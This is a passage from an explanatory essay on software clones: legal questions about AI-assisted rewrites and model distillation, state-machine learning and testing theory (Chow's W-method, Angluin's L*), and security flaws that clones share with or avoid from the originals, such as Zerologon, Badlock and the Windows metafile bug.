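Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that in November the developers of Asahi Linux, which runs on Apple's computers, switched their code from the MIT license to the GPL, a stricter relative of the LGPL. They switched after finding what they considered license laundering with AI. The GPL can help them only against rewrites that a court would call derivative.

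### Is a trained model like an engineer who has read the code?

Meeker suggests that an AI can be a neutral party between the person who describes a program and the person who reimplements it. That would work only if the model had no prior knowledge of the program, and Claude had detailed knowledge of chardet. When Blanchard asked it to describe the library from memory, it explained the tables of states, how they classify bytes, and how the library breaks ties. But it left out several detectors, got one formula wrong, and invented names for states that have none in the code.

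An engineer who had read the code some years ago might describe the design about as well as Claude did. But Blanchard asked only for a description, not for the code. To test for stored text, someone would give the model the first lines of an old file and check whether it continued them correctly. Claude's mistakes show that its memory was imperfect, but they are weak evidence of whether it could reproduce a particular passage.

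US judges have disagreed about whether training a model is like teaching a person. In Bartz v. Anthropic (2025), a case about books, Judge Alsup likened it to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Chhabria rejected that comparison because a child who learns to write can't produce endless competing works. German law may also treat people and models differently. A person who memorizes a song hasn't made a copy in the legal sense, but in GEMA v. OpenAI (2025) a Munich court held that a model that returned song lyrics almost word for word contained copies of them.

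For a rewrite, the comparison between a model and a human reader may matter less than people expect. If the model does count as a reader of the original, its user has to concede access, and the case then depends on similarity, just as it would for a person. Unlike an engineer, a model can't reliably testify about what it remembered, but an investigator can give the same version of the model the same specification a hundred times and see how often old code comes out. Nobody can easily repeat NEC's experiment, because that would take an equally capable model that had never seen chardet.

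A model is in a better position to rewrite secret code independently than public code. In October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas released open-source replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, which he had built with Claude Opus 5.5. He calls them clean-room versions and says they are at a very early stage. Claude presumably never trained on Adobe's source code, so its position is closer to that of Phoenix's programmers than it was when it rewrote chardet. Guadamuz (2026) notes in *Recreating Adobe* that the Photoshop replacement relies on Adobe's published description of its file format, but that outsiders don't yet know how much of the code Claude wrote or how closely Thomas directed it. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) predicts lawsuits over copied functions and interfaces. SAS and Google v. Oracle suggest that Adobe would have difficulty with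 a claim about functions alone. Blanchard wrote that no court had yet ruled on a rewrite made with AI.

### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developers don't copy the teacher's code or weights, so they resemble developers who clone a program by testing how it behaves. Copyright is of little use to the teacher's owner. US copyright law requires a human author, as an appeals court confirmed in Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), so many of a model's raw answers probably aren't copyrighted. OpenAI's terms also give customers any rights that do exist in the answers.

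Thomson Reuters v. Ross (2025) doesn't contradict this. The trial judge rejected Ross's fair-use defense for training a legal search tool on material derived from a competitor's summaries of court decisions, but the competitor's human editors had written those summaries.

AI companies therefore rely on contracts. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms have a similar ban. In February 2026, Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It said they had violated its terms of service and did not claim copyright infringement.

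Courts can enforce such terms. SAS also sued World Programming in the United States. World Programming's license barred it from reverse engineering, and SAS won about $79 million for breach of that license, fraud and unfair trade practices. An appeals court upheld the award in 2017. In Europe, the directive had overridden the license, though World Programming had studied the same program in the same way.

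The directive probably wouldn't protect someone who distills a model. It covers people who are entitled to use a copy of a program, and a customer who sends questions to a model over the internet receives no copy. Training a student also isn't obviously a way to find out the ideas behind the teacher. But the contract binds only those who agreed to it, so if a customer posts thousands of a model's answers online, it doesn't bind another company that trains on them.

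Trade secret law might reach further. In Compulife v. Newman (2020), the defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes from an insurance-price website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a US appeals court held that collecting so many might still amount to taking the trade secret in the underlying database. A company whose model had answered millions of a competitor's automated questions could make a similar argument, though it would have to persuade a court that the model's abilities are also a trade secret.

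## How much of a system's behavior can testing establish?

Courts look at how a builder found out what the original system does. Since the 1950s, mathematicians have worked on a separate question, whether the builder found out everything. This is difficult because most systems' responses depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one. If a program always gave the same response to the same input, a tester could try the inputs one by one. But a log-in service may refuse the right password after three wrong ones, so the tester has to try sequences of inputs, and there are far more sequences than single inputs.

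### A sealed machine

The usual model of such a system is a machine with a finite number of states. A state is whatever the machine has kept from earlier inputs that can still affect its responses. For each state and input, the model gives one output and one next state. The log-in service needs four states and has two inputs, a good password (G) and a bad one (B).

| State | On G | On B |
|---|---|---|
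| Fresh | Accepts, stays fresh | Refuses, goes to one failure |
| One failure | Accepts, goes back to fresh | Refuses, goes to two failures |
| Two failures | Accepts, goes back to fresh | Refuses, goes to locked |
| Locked | Refuses, stays locked | Refuses, stays locked |

Two machines are behaviorally equivalent if, starting fresh, they give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. A service that counts failures up from zero, one that counts down from three, and one that rereads a list of recent attempts are all equivalent, and no outside test could tell them apart. Even perfect testing could recover at most the smallest machine with the right behavior, which is the table above.

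In 1956 Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, imagined an experimenter who can send inputs to a machine in a sealed box and read its outputs. He proved that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine. For any experiment, some other machine would give the same outputs but differ in a longer experiment. For example, if the longest test of the log-in service had 1,000 inputs, a service that behaves normally for 1,000 inputs and then accepts any password would have passed. Such a service needs only an added counter, which gives it about 4,000 states.

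Once the service has locked, it rejects every request, so testers can't learn any more from it. They therefore need a way to reset it or a supply of fresh copies.

The result changes if the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states. If two machines with n and m states differ at all, they differ on some sequence of at most n + m − 1 inputs. For example, a one-state service that never locks differs from the one in the table on the four-input sequence BBBG. Trying every sequence up to that maximum length would therefore show whether two machines behave identically. But for two machines with 11 states each and five possible inputs, there are about 477 trillion sequences of the maximum length, 21 inputs.

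### Chow's shorter list

Most of those sequences are unnecessary, as Chow (1978) proved in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*. Chow, also at Bell Labs, wanted to check a design against what its specification required. For someone building a clone, the clone takes the place of the design, and the reference system supplies the right answers. The method then works like this:

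1. Count the clone's states, n, and decide on m, the largest number of states the reference system might have.
2. List the routes, which are input sequences that take the clone to each of its states and then try each input there.
3. List some endings that tell the clone's states apart. For the log-in service these are G, BG and BBG. A fresh service accepts the good password in all three. With one failure it refuses in BBG, with two it also refuses in BG, and when locked it always refuses.
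4. Between each route and each ending, insert every possible sequence of up to m − n inputs.
5. Reset both systems before each test, send them the same inputs, and compare the outputs.

In Chow's notation, P is the set of routes, X the set of inputs and W the set of endings. The tests are P·Z, where Z = W ∪ X·W ∪ … ∪ Xᵐ⁻ⁿ·W and the dot means "followed by". Other researchers named the technique the W-method after the endings.

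The endings are there to catch a clone that gives the right output but moves to the wrong state. Suppose a clone of the log-in service forgets to clear the count after a successful log-in. A tester who tries every input once in every state sees only correct responses, including the one to BG. Following the route BG with the ending BBG exposes the fault, because the original accepts the last password but the clone has already locked.

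The inserted inputs detect states that the clone lacks. The reference system may have a state that responds to every ending like one the clone has, and differs only one or two inputs later. Chow proved that each extra inserted input separates at least one more such state, until the tests distinguish all m states. If the two systems respond identically to every test on the list and the reference system has no more than m states, they are equivalent.

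With k inputs and w endings, the list has at most (nk + 1) × w × (1 + k + … + kᵐ⁻ⁿ) tests. For a fixed clone, each extra state the tester allows for multiplies the number of tests by about k. Chow tried the method by hand on three designs, assuming no extra states. The simplified telephone-switching design had 11 states and five inputs and needed 135 tests, compared with the 477 trillion above. Multiplying 135 by five for each extra state gives the following.

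| Extra states allowed | Tests | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 135 | Under a second |
| 5 | About 420,000 | 7 minutes |
| 10 | About 1.3 billion | 15 days |
| 15 | About 4 trillion | 130 years |

Chow's method cannot determine m, the maximum number of states the system is assumed to have, so Chow left it to human judgment, usually based on the design. Engineers checking their own work can reasonably make that estimate, but it is much harder for outsiders examining someone else's product. The hardware does set an upper limit. An IBM PC with 64 kilobytes of memory had 524,288 bits, so it could have at most 2 to the power of 524,288 states, ignoring its disks and processor. Peleska (2008), in a tutorial on Chow's theorem, notes that such limits always exist but are far too large for this kind of testing to be practical.

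Chow's method also models only a program's control structure, meaning the order of its operations, and leaves out what they do to the data. He thought very few real programs could be modeled completely as finite-state machines.

### Learning a machine by asking questions

Chow's method needs a model to check. Dana Angluin, a computer scientist at Yale, showed how to build one from scratch in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987). Her algorithm, L*, assumes a teacher who answers two kinds of question. The learner can ask how the machine responds to a particular sequence, or propose a complete model and ask whether it is right. If the model is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the model and the machine differ.

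Angluin's original version was for machines that give a single yes or no to each whole sequence. The log-in service responds to every input, so the run below uses a later variant for such machines. The learner keeps a table. Each row stands for what the learner has sent so far, each column for an ending, and each entry is the response to the last input. (A column for B would always contain "refuses", so it can be left out.)

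1. The learner begins with an empty row and the ending G. The service accepts G when fresh, and also after one G or one B. Every row looks the same, so the learner proposes a one-state model in which good passwords always work.
2. The teacher rejects the model with the counterexample BBBG.
3. The learner adds rows for B, BB, BBB and BBBG. After BBB the service refuses G, so there are at least two states.
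4. The fresh row and the BB row still look the same, but one more B takes the first to an accepting row and the second to a refusing one. They can't be the same state. The learner therefore adds the ending BG, which separates them.
5. Now the fresh row and the B row look the same, and one more B again leads to rows that differ. The learner adds BBG.

| Sent so far | Then G | Then BG | Then BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
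| Nothing | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| B | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| BB | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| BBB | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

There are four different rows, so the model has four states. The endings are the ones Chow's method would use. To find where an input leads, the learner adds it to a row's sequence and finds the existing row that matches the result. Adding G to BB gives a row identical to the first, so a good password after two failures clears the count. The row for BBBG is the same as the row for BBB. The learner proposes this model and the teacher accepts it.

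*Learning Automata* (Smofsky and Panangaden, 2024) calls a table "consistent" when it passes the check in steps 4 and 5, and "closed" when every row extended by one input matches a row the learner already has. If the table isn't closed, the learner adds the unmatched row as a new state.

Angluin proved that L* always finds the smallest correct machine, and that the number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples. L* avoids the exponential growth of Chow's list because the teacher does the hard work of finding counterexamples such as BBBG.

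### Replacing the teacher

No such teacher exists in practice. A Windows server will respond to any request Samba's developers send, but its responses can't show that their model of it is right for every possible sequence of requests. Someone at Microsoft with the source code might be able to show this, with a great deal of work. An outsider has to look for counterexamples by testing.

In the example, a tester who tried all 14 sequences of up to three inputs would find no difference and accept the one-state model. Of the 16 sequences of four inputs, only BBBG reveals the mistake. If the service locked after ten failures instead of three, the shortest counterexample would be one of the 2,048 sequences of eleven inputs.

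One substitute is random testing. In Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), the learner draws inputs at random and compares the model's predictions with the machine's responses. A mismatch serves as the counterexample, and if enough draws produce none, the learner treats the model as right. This guarantee is weaker, since the model is only probably close to the truth. Each new guess also gives the learner another chance to accept a bad model, so Angluin increases the number of draws each time. To be 95 percent sure of ending with a model that is wrong on at most one input in a thousand, the learner would test the first guess about 3,700 times, the second about 4,400 times, and so on.

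The other common substitute is Chow's W-method, with the learner's model in the role of the clone.

### State machines learned from TLS

The TLS protocol encrypts most web traffic. A client and a server begin with a handshake, in which they agree on keys. Each then sends a ChangeCipherSpec message to announce that it will encrypt from then on, and a Finished message with a keyed summary of the handshake, which lets the other side detect tampering. They should exchange data only after these steps.

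De Ruiter and Poll (2015), in *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*, used a version of L* to learn how nine TLS implementations handle these messages. They wrote a program that turned each abstract input, such as "send Finished", into a real network message. For the main comparison of servers, they used eight kinds of message and allowed for two states beyond those already in the model. The models had 6 to 16 states, and each took from six minutes to more than eight hours to learn.

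They also shortened the W-method by ending each test once the server closed the connection, since after that it responds to everything in the same way. On one GnuTLS server, this reduced the tests for checking models from 68,578 to 4,126, and the total time from over four hours to 27 minutes. The resulting model had nine states either way.

De Ruiter and Poll found that no two of nine TLS implementations had the same model, partly because the TLS standard leaves many error responses to the programmer. They looked in the models for extra states and unexpected routes to the exchange of data, and found new security flaws in three implementations.

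- In GnuTLS, a heartbeat request (a message for keeping a connection alive) sent during the handshake led into a second set of states that resembled the normal ones. The program was discarding its record of the handshake so far, which defeated the check for tampering.
- Java's built-in TLS library had two routes to the exchange of data. In one, the client left out ChangeCipherSpec, and the server then accepted unencrypted data from it. Another research group found this flaw independently.
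- In OpenSSL, a second ChangeCipherSpec after the handshake made the server use the same keys in both directions.

The developers fixed all three. The next GnuTLS version that De Ruiter and Poll tested had 7 states instead of 12.

This is quite strong evidence that outside testing can reveal structure the programmers had missed, though it didn't always reveal the reason for that structure. The GnuTLS model showed that a heartbeat request had some lasting effect, but De Ruiter and Poll had to read the source code to find out that the program was emptying a buffer.

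OpenSSL also violated the assumption that a system has a finite number of states. It stored heartbeat requests that arrived during the handshake and answered them afterward. A client could send any number of these requests, and each number needed its own state, so the model kept growing. De Ruiter and Poll got a model only by removing heartbeat messages from the list of inputs.

They give two examples of flaws their method would miss. The first is a deliberate backdoor that opens when a client sends the same message 100 times. It needs roughly a hundred hidden states, and they had allowed for two. With eight kinds of message, allowing for a hundred would multiply the number of tests by 8 to the power of 100, a number with 91 digits. The second is Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL bug from 2014. An attacker sent a heartbeat request that claimed to be longer than it was, and the server filled out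 its reply with data from its own memory. More tests wouldn't have caught this, because a learned model covers only the responses to inputs on the list, and their list didn't contain a request with a false length.

Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, tried state learning on servers run by other people. They started with 7,337 domains and obtained 1,304 models, using up to 60 kinds of input. Two domains responded to damaged messages in a way that could help an attacker decrypt traffic, and eleven let a client bypass the tampering check, a new flaw in Citrix's NetScaler.

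Real servers don't always respond the same way twice. A site may split its traffic among machines running different software, or a reply may arrive after the tester has stopped waiting. When the responses differed, Maehren and colleagues sent the same sequence seven times and kept the most common response. This makes learning possible, but it can hide a rare fault because the less common responses are discarded. The Windows NT server that gave inconsistent results in Tridgell's lock tests might have looked quite consistent under this rule.

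### Three calculations

The practical limits depend on how many possibilities there are and on whether a wrong guess gives any hint about the right one.

At 1,000 a second, Samba's protocol scanner would get through all 65,536 command numbers in 66 seconds.

Suppose a server does something unusual for a single 64-bit value and responds to every other value in the same way. Trying all 18 quintillion or so values at a million a second would take about 585,000 years, and finding the special one would take half that on average. Choosing the values cleverly doesn't help. Angluin proves this for values of n bits by imagining an opponent who answers "no" to each guess and hasn't yet settled on the special value. The opponent can do this for 2ⁿ − 1 guesses without contradicting any earlier answer. The ideal teacher from L* would reveal the value at once, because the learner could propose that no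 value is special and the teacher would return the value as a counterexample.

The secret password constant that Allison recovered by asking a Microsoft programmer a question was exactly this size, eight bytes.

Suppose a tester sends a million random inputs to a clone and the reference system and sees no difference. If the two differ on a fraction ε of such inputs, the chance of a million agreements in a row is (1 − ε)^1,000,000, which is about 5 percent when ε is 3 in a million. The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate of disagreement is no higher than about 3 in a million. In general, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of tests, so ten times as many tests give a bound ten times lower. At a rate of 3 in a million, a server that handles 1,000 requests a second would still return about 260 wrong responses a day.

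The bound holds only for inputs that come from the same random source as the tests. For example, a clone of the log-in service might refuse every password. A tester who sends a million random passwords to both the clone and the original, with a reset before each, will almost certainly see both systems refuse them all. The tester can correctly conclude that the two differ on fewer than 3 in a million random passwords, but the clone is useless because real users mostly type the right password.

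If a system keeps state, the tester also has to draw whole sequences of inputs and reset the system between them, so the bound applies only to sequences of that kind and length. Tridgell's lock-testing program confined its locks to 100 bytes so that they would collide often. This made it good at finding faults, but a run that found none would be weak evidence of how often an ordinary office would meet one. To estimate that rate for a particular office, the tester would have to draw sequences at random from that office's recorded traffic, and do so again whenever the office installed new software.

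## What is a compatible clone good for, and what does it leave unknown?

Many clones fail because they don't support some of the requests that programs send, long before their error rate matters. How many requests a clone needs to support depends on which programs people want to run.

### How many system calls are enough

The best data on this comes from Linux, whose programs ask the kernel for services through system calls, of which the version in use in 2015 defined 320. Several research systems imitate Linux by supporting some of these calls, and their builders used to report progress by counting the calls they supported. *A Study of Modern Linux API Usage and Compatibility* (Tsai, Jain and colleagues, 2016) examined what that count meant for users.

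They took all 30,976 software packages in the Ubuntu 15.04 collection and worked out which system calls each could make. They did this by disassembling the compiled programs and following every path, including those through shared libraries. They then used a voluntary survey of about 2.9 million Ubuntu and Debian installations to see how common each package was. From this they defined a measure called weighted completeness:

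1. List the system calls that the new system supports.
2. Mark a package as supported if the list includes every call it could make, and if the same is true of every package it depends on.
3. Add up the shares of machines that have each supported package, and divide by the same sum for all packages.

For example, suppose there are only three packages, installed on 100, 50 and 10 percent of machines. A system that supports the first and third scores (1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 69 percent. The score estimates what fraction of the packages on a typical machine would work.

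Tsai and colleagues ranked the calls by how many installations needed them and calculated how the score changes as a builder adds them in that order. The last column is simple division.

| Calls supported | Weighted completeness | Points gained per added call |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.12% | 0.03 |
| 81 | 10.68% | 0.23 |
| 145 | 50.09% | 0.62 |
| 202 | 90.61% | 0.71 |
| 272 | 100% | 0.13 |

A clone that supports only the first 40 calls runs almost nothing, because even the simplest program needs about that many. Adding the next 160 or so makes most programs work, and only a few programs need the last 70. A builder can therefore stop at 202 calls and run about nine-tenths of what people install. But the typical machine would still have a program that failed, because on every installation each of 224 calls was needed by at least one program.

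Which calls a clone supports matters more than how many. FreeBSD, another free operating system, had a Linux layer with 225 calls but scored only 62.3 percent because it lacked a few that many programs use. A well-chosen set of 202 could have scored 90 percent. The researchers' own system, Graphene, supported 143 calls and scored 0.42 percent, and adding two scheduling calls would have raised that to 21.1 percent. Yet the slides for *A Study of Modern Linux API Usage and Compatibility* show Graphene running the Apache web server and the compiler gcc in 2013, with only 131 calls. It would have been useful to someone who wanted a web server, though not a desktop.

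These figures probably overstate the work, because a program may contain a call that it never makes in practice or can do without. *Loupe* (2023), a paper about a tool that tests this by running programs, reports that half the applications supported by OSv, another system that imitates Linux, needed only 37 calls. A developer who recorded every call those applications made and implemented them all would have written 142, and the paper estimates that OSv's developers had written 92. But the count of 37 probably understates the work, because a call that a program can do without during a test might still matter to some user later.

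Tsai and colleagues counted a call as supported if it existed, assumed that fixing its rarer cases would be routine, and left bug compatibility out of the study. A single call can also include many operations. The ioctl call, which controls devices, had 635, and every installation needed 52 of them.

### Hyrum's law

The rarer cases matter more as the number of users grows. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, noticed that almost any change he made to widely used internal software broke something, even if the documentation had never promised the old behavior. He concluded that with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". Programmers call this Hyrum's law.

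Suppose a function lists the files in a folder, and its manual doesn't specify an order. If the function happens to return the names alphabetically, some programmers won't notice that their programs need to sort them. A clone that returns the names in another order is consistent with the manual but breaks those programs.

The more users a clone has, the more programs it has to run, and the more likely it is that at least one of them depends on a given quirk. If one program in 100,000 depends on a certain quirk, a clone that has to run ten programs has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of needing it, while a clone that has to run a million has a chance of over 99.99 percent. So Graphene could do without most of Linux's quirks while its users wanted only a few programs, whereas Wine's developers are still fixing problems with games from the 1990s.

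Taken literally, the law is too strong. Tsai and colleagues found 18 system calls that no package in the collection used, so a clone of Linux could omit them and nobody who used only those packages would notice. But they also found programs that still tried calls Linux had removed. About 7 percent of installations, for example, had a program that tried nfsservctl in case the kernel was an old one. A clone doesn't have to support that call, but it does have to refuse it in a way those programs expect.

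The law also constrains the owner of the original. Feathers points out in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* that users can force a system's makers to keep behavior they never wanted. Linux's developers had spent 15 years telling programmers to stop using a troublesome call named signal, and still couldn't remove it from the 32-bit version. So a clone maker may copy behavior that the owner regrets.

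### The metafile flaw

A clone's developers may unknowingly reproduce a security flaw in the original, which is a serious problem. Whether they reproduce it gives some evidence of how much they understood.

A Windows metafile stores a picture as a list of drawing commands. One command, SetAbortProc, came from printing, where it gave Windows the address of a function to run so that the user could cancel a print job. Toulouse (2006) writes in *Looking at the WMF issue how did it get there* that Microsoft's programmers wrote the command before metafiles existed and carried it over with the other drawing commands around 1990, when Windows trusted such files completely. But in a metafile, the function's code can come from whoever made the picture, and by late 2005 attackers were using pictures to run their own code on other people's computers.

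Wine had the same flaw. Moore (2006), in *Microsoft patches WMF... Wine is still exploitable?*, posted the part of Wine's source that took the data in the command and treated it as the function to run. The US government's vulnerability database, in NVD's *CVE-2006-0106*, describes it as the same vulnerability "but in a different codebase". (Each CVE number identifies one entry in a public catalog of security flaws.)

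Some people suspected that someone at Microsoft had planted the flaw, and the security writer Steve Gibson argued that the function didn't behave as documented. Peter Ferrie of the security company Symantec disagreed. His *Wine: Windows Metafile SETABORTPROC vulnerability* (2006) explains that Wine was vulnerable because its developers had followed the documentation, which described the function exactly as it behaved. This is good evidence against a hidden trick, because outsiders reproduced the flaw from a public description.

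So Wine's developers understood what the function was supposed to do, but they hadn't noticed that the request might come from a stranger's file. At least some people at Microsoft had, because Toulouse says Internet Explorer refused to process this kind of command for that reason. The function's description didn't include this warning, and a clone maker who tested SetAbortProc would only have confirmed that it worked.

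ReactOS escaped the WMF bug because it was a less complete clone. One of its developers explained, in a thread that includes Bosma (2006), *WMF Bug / SetAbortProc*, that the function didn't exist in ReactOS yet. In the same thread, Martin warned that "whoever implements this function must be very careful".

### Zerologon

In 2020 Tom Tervoort of the security firm Secura found a worse case, which he named Zerologon. It allowed anyone on a company's network to take over its domain controllers, the servers that check log-ins. The fault was in Netlogon, the protocol a computer uses to prove to a controller that it knows its own password.

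Each side first sends the other eight bytes, which are supposed to be random. Both then compute a key from these bytes and the password. The computer encrypts its own eight bytes with the key and sends the result, and the controller does the same calculation to check it. The encryption method works one byte at a time:

1. Take a block of 16 bytes, encrypt it with the key, and keep only the first byte of the result.
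2. Combine that byte with the next byte of the message to make a byte of output. If both are zero, the output is zero.
3. Drop the first byte of the block, add the output byte at the end, and go back to step 1.

The block's starting value should be different every time, but Netlogon always used zeros, as Red Hat's *CVE-2020-1472* explains. An attacker could therefore send eight zeros as the "random" bytes. For one key in 256, the first byte from step 1 is also zero, so the output is zero, the block remains all zeros, and every later byte is zero too. Without knowing the key, the attacker could claim that the encrypted result was eight zeros and keep trying. Each attempt produced a new key, so it took 256 attempts on average. Controllers didn't lock a computer's account after failed attempts, as the log-in service in the earlier example would have done.

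Bartlett (2020) wrote in *Samba impact of "ZeroLogon"* that Samba implemented the protocol "faithfully" and so fell "to the same fault in the cryptosystem design". Its developers had to copy the fault to be compatible, because a Samba controller with a random starting value would have calculated a different result from every Windows computer and rejected them all.

Samba's developers knew exactly what their code computed. When Bartlett described the method loosely in his report, his colleague Simo Sorce supplied the exact name of the cipher and added "with all zero IV", meaning a starting value of zeros. But they had missed the consequence of that zero value, as Microsoft had for years.

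The discovery of a flaw in Windows didn't show whether Samba had it too. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 August 2020 and Secura its paper on 11 September, according to CERT-EU's *Zerologon Critical Vulnerability Affecting Windows Domain Controllers* (2020). Nobody had managed to reach the Samba team beforehand. On 16 September, Bartlett, in *Does CVE-2020-1472 impact samba AD domains?*, told a user that he had spent the afternoon reading Samba's code and hadn't found anything that would lessen the flaw's impact.

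Most up-to-date Samba servers were safe from the known attacks because these needed Netlogon connections that weren't signed or encrypted, which Samba had refused by default since version 4.8, released in 2018. Stefan Metzmacher had made that change in December 2017 because he thought no client should still be using the older kind of connection. Samba's *Unauthenticated domain takeover via netlogon ("ZeroLogon")* credits him with avoiding the bug in advance, though he didn't know the bug existed.

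Samba then also copied Microsoft's repair. Microsoft told Bartlett and his colleague Gary Lockyer over the phone that Windows now rejected a client's random bytes if the first five were identical. This check rejects a legitimate client by chance about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

### Badlock

Metzmacher also found a flaw that Windows and Samba shared, before Microsoft knew of it. Samba's developers were testing their software at a Microsoft event in June 2015 when another company's tool sent it a malformed packet. The packet exposed a fault in how Samba handled remote procedure calls, which let one machine run commands on another. According to Red Hat's *How Badlock was discovered and fixed*, this first fault was specific to Samba. While fixing it, Metzmacher found about twenty kinds of error in Samba's code and began to wonder whether some of them pointed to a weakness in the protocol.

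When an administrator logs in to a Windows network, their machine makes a series of these calls to a domain controller and asks for encryption. According to heise online's *Badlock*, an attacker who can intercept the traffic can redirect a call to the service that manages user accounts and remove the request for encryption. The controller would accept this, giving the attacker an administrator's connection to the list of users. Metzmacher (2016), in *Badlock*, says he wrote a program that used this trick to extract a Windows domain's whole database, including all its secret keys. He and Jeremy Allison reported the flaw to Microsoft on 31 July 2015.

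Fixing it took until April 2016. Metzmacher proposed a simple change and some more thorough ones, but the thorough ones failed Microsoft's tests for compatibility with existing software, so the two sides postponed them. Allison also warned Apple, Oracle, Huawei and three other companies that had written their own versions of the protocol.

Badlock has one CVE number for Samba and another for Windows, but CERT/CC's *Microsoft Windows and Samba may allow spoofing of authenticated users ("Badlock")* (2016) notes that several related flaws existed only in Samba. For example, some Windows services already refused unprotected connections, but Samba lacked most of those checks. Its developers could easily have missed them because ordinary Windows clients always ask for protection and so never trigger a refusal.

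Security largely consists of such refusals, so it is a weak point of any clone built by watching the original. A clone can also miss security fixes made to the original. In 2015 Microsoft fixed a flaw that let any machine in a domain request other machines' session keys. Metzmacher later came across the flaw while researching something else and discovered that Samba had a worse form, in which the attacker didn't need to belong to the domain.

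### Flaws that stayed where they were

Coding mistakes usually don't spread this way. The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, an attack program that exploits the best-known flaw in Microsoft's file sharing. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the program in April 2017, and the WannaCry worm used it a month later to spread across the world.

The flaw was in code that converts a list of extra file attributes from OS/2 format to Windows NT format. Windows stored the list's size in 32 bits, but one step treated it as a 16-bit number. A simplified example in slides by tralsesec uses a list of 65,537 bytes. The lowest 16 bits of that number equal 1, so the server sets aside one byte of memory and copies all 65,537 bytes there, overwriting the memory that follows.

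Samba accepts the same lists but converts them with its own code, which didn't contain this error. Its developers could not have copied the error without disassembling Microsoft's server, and they had no reason to, since no legitimate program depends on it.

A serious flaw in Samba itself came to light in the same month as WannaCry. A client can ask a Samba server to open a named channel for remote calls. If Samba didn't recognize the name, it looked for an add-on module with that name and loaded it. Samba didn't reject names containing a slash, so a client could upload a file to a shared folder, give the file's full path as the name, and have the server run it. This flaw, CVE-2017-7494, had been in Samba since version 3.5 in 2010, and Windows had no equivalent.

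| Flaw | In Windows | In the clone | What the clone's authors understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metafiles (CVE-2005-4560 and CVE-2006-0106) | Yes | Wine, but not ReactOS | What the function did, but not that a stranger's file could use it |
| Badlock (CVE-2016-0128 and CVE-2016-2118) | Yes | Samba | Nothing of the danger until one of them discovered it in both systems |
| Zerologon (CVE-2020-1472) | Yes | Samba, unless it required protected connections | The exact calculation, but not how to cheat it |
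| EternalBlue (CVE-2017-0144) | Yes | No | They hadn't reproduced the faulty step, so there was nothing to understand |
| Module loading (CVE-2017-7494) | No | Samba | They wrote it themselves and overlooked what a slash would do |

Five cases can't establish a rule, especially when all of them are famous, but the pattern is what one would expect. If two machines must agree on something, both will contain it, including its mistakes. A program's internal arithmetic on memory is private unless other programs have come to rely on the result.

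Comparing two systems also can't reveal a flaw they share. If a tester had sent eight zeros to a Windows controller and a Samba one millions of times, both would have granted access about once in every 256 attempts, so differential testing would have found no difference in this behavior.

### Do independent programmers make the same mistakes?

The EternalBlue case might suggest that separate authors make separate mistakes. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to use this to make systems safer. If three teams separately wrote a flight-control program and the aircraft followed the majority, two programs would have to fail at once to cause harm. If each program fails on one in a thousand inputs and the failures are independent, a given pair fails together on one in a million.

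John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program from one specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of an older program they had tested heavily.

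The versions rarely failed, with an average failure rate of about 7 in 10,000, and six never failed at all. The worst failed on 9,656 of a million inputs, and even that one had about a 1 in 7 chance of passing 200 random tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 inputs with shared failures, a tenth as many.

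Some of the students made the same logical error, and others made different errors that showed up on the same awkward inputs, so their shared failures don't mean that they copied from one another. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a mathematical reason for such failures a year earlier, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 99 percent of inputs are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and on the other 1 percent each programmer has a 7 percent chance of error. Each program then fails on 0.07 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two given programs would fail together on about one in two million inputs. The true rate is 1 percent of 0.07 × 0.07, or about one in 20,000, which is a hundred times as often, even if the two programmers never met.

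Critics, chiefly the method's champion Algirdas Avižienis and his group at UCLA, objected that the experiment didn't follow the method properly. They said that the programmers were students, the problem was small, and 200 tests were too weak a check. Avižienis's group ran its own study with a stricter procedure, in which teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages, and reported few faults in common. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had never claimed the method was useless, only that nobody could assume the versions failed independently when calculating its reliability.

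That limited claim holds up, because one well-run counterexample is enough to disprove a general assumption, and the arithmetic about hard inputs doesn't depend on who the programmers were. The tenfold figure is less likely to apply elsewhere, because better programmers or more testing could change it, and six versions are too few to measure rare coincidences well.

Both Windows and Samba have had trouble with the attribute lists from OS/2. In 2013, four years before EternalBlue, Samba's developers fixed an error in their code for reading these lists that let a number grow too large for the space that stored it. An attacker could use the error only to make the server run out of memory, and it was a different mistake from the one in Windows. But two groups of programmers who never saw each other's code both mishandled the size of the same list, which suggests that it was hard to get right.

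Knight and Leveson's experiment couldn't have found a flaw like Zerologon. They judged each of the 27 versions against a program written to the same requirements, so a mistake in the requirements would have appeared in every version and counted as a correct answer.

### Where clones have been good enough

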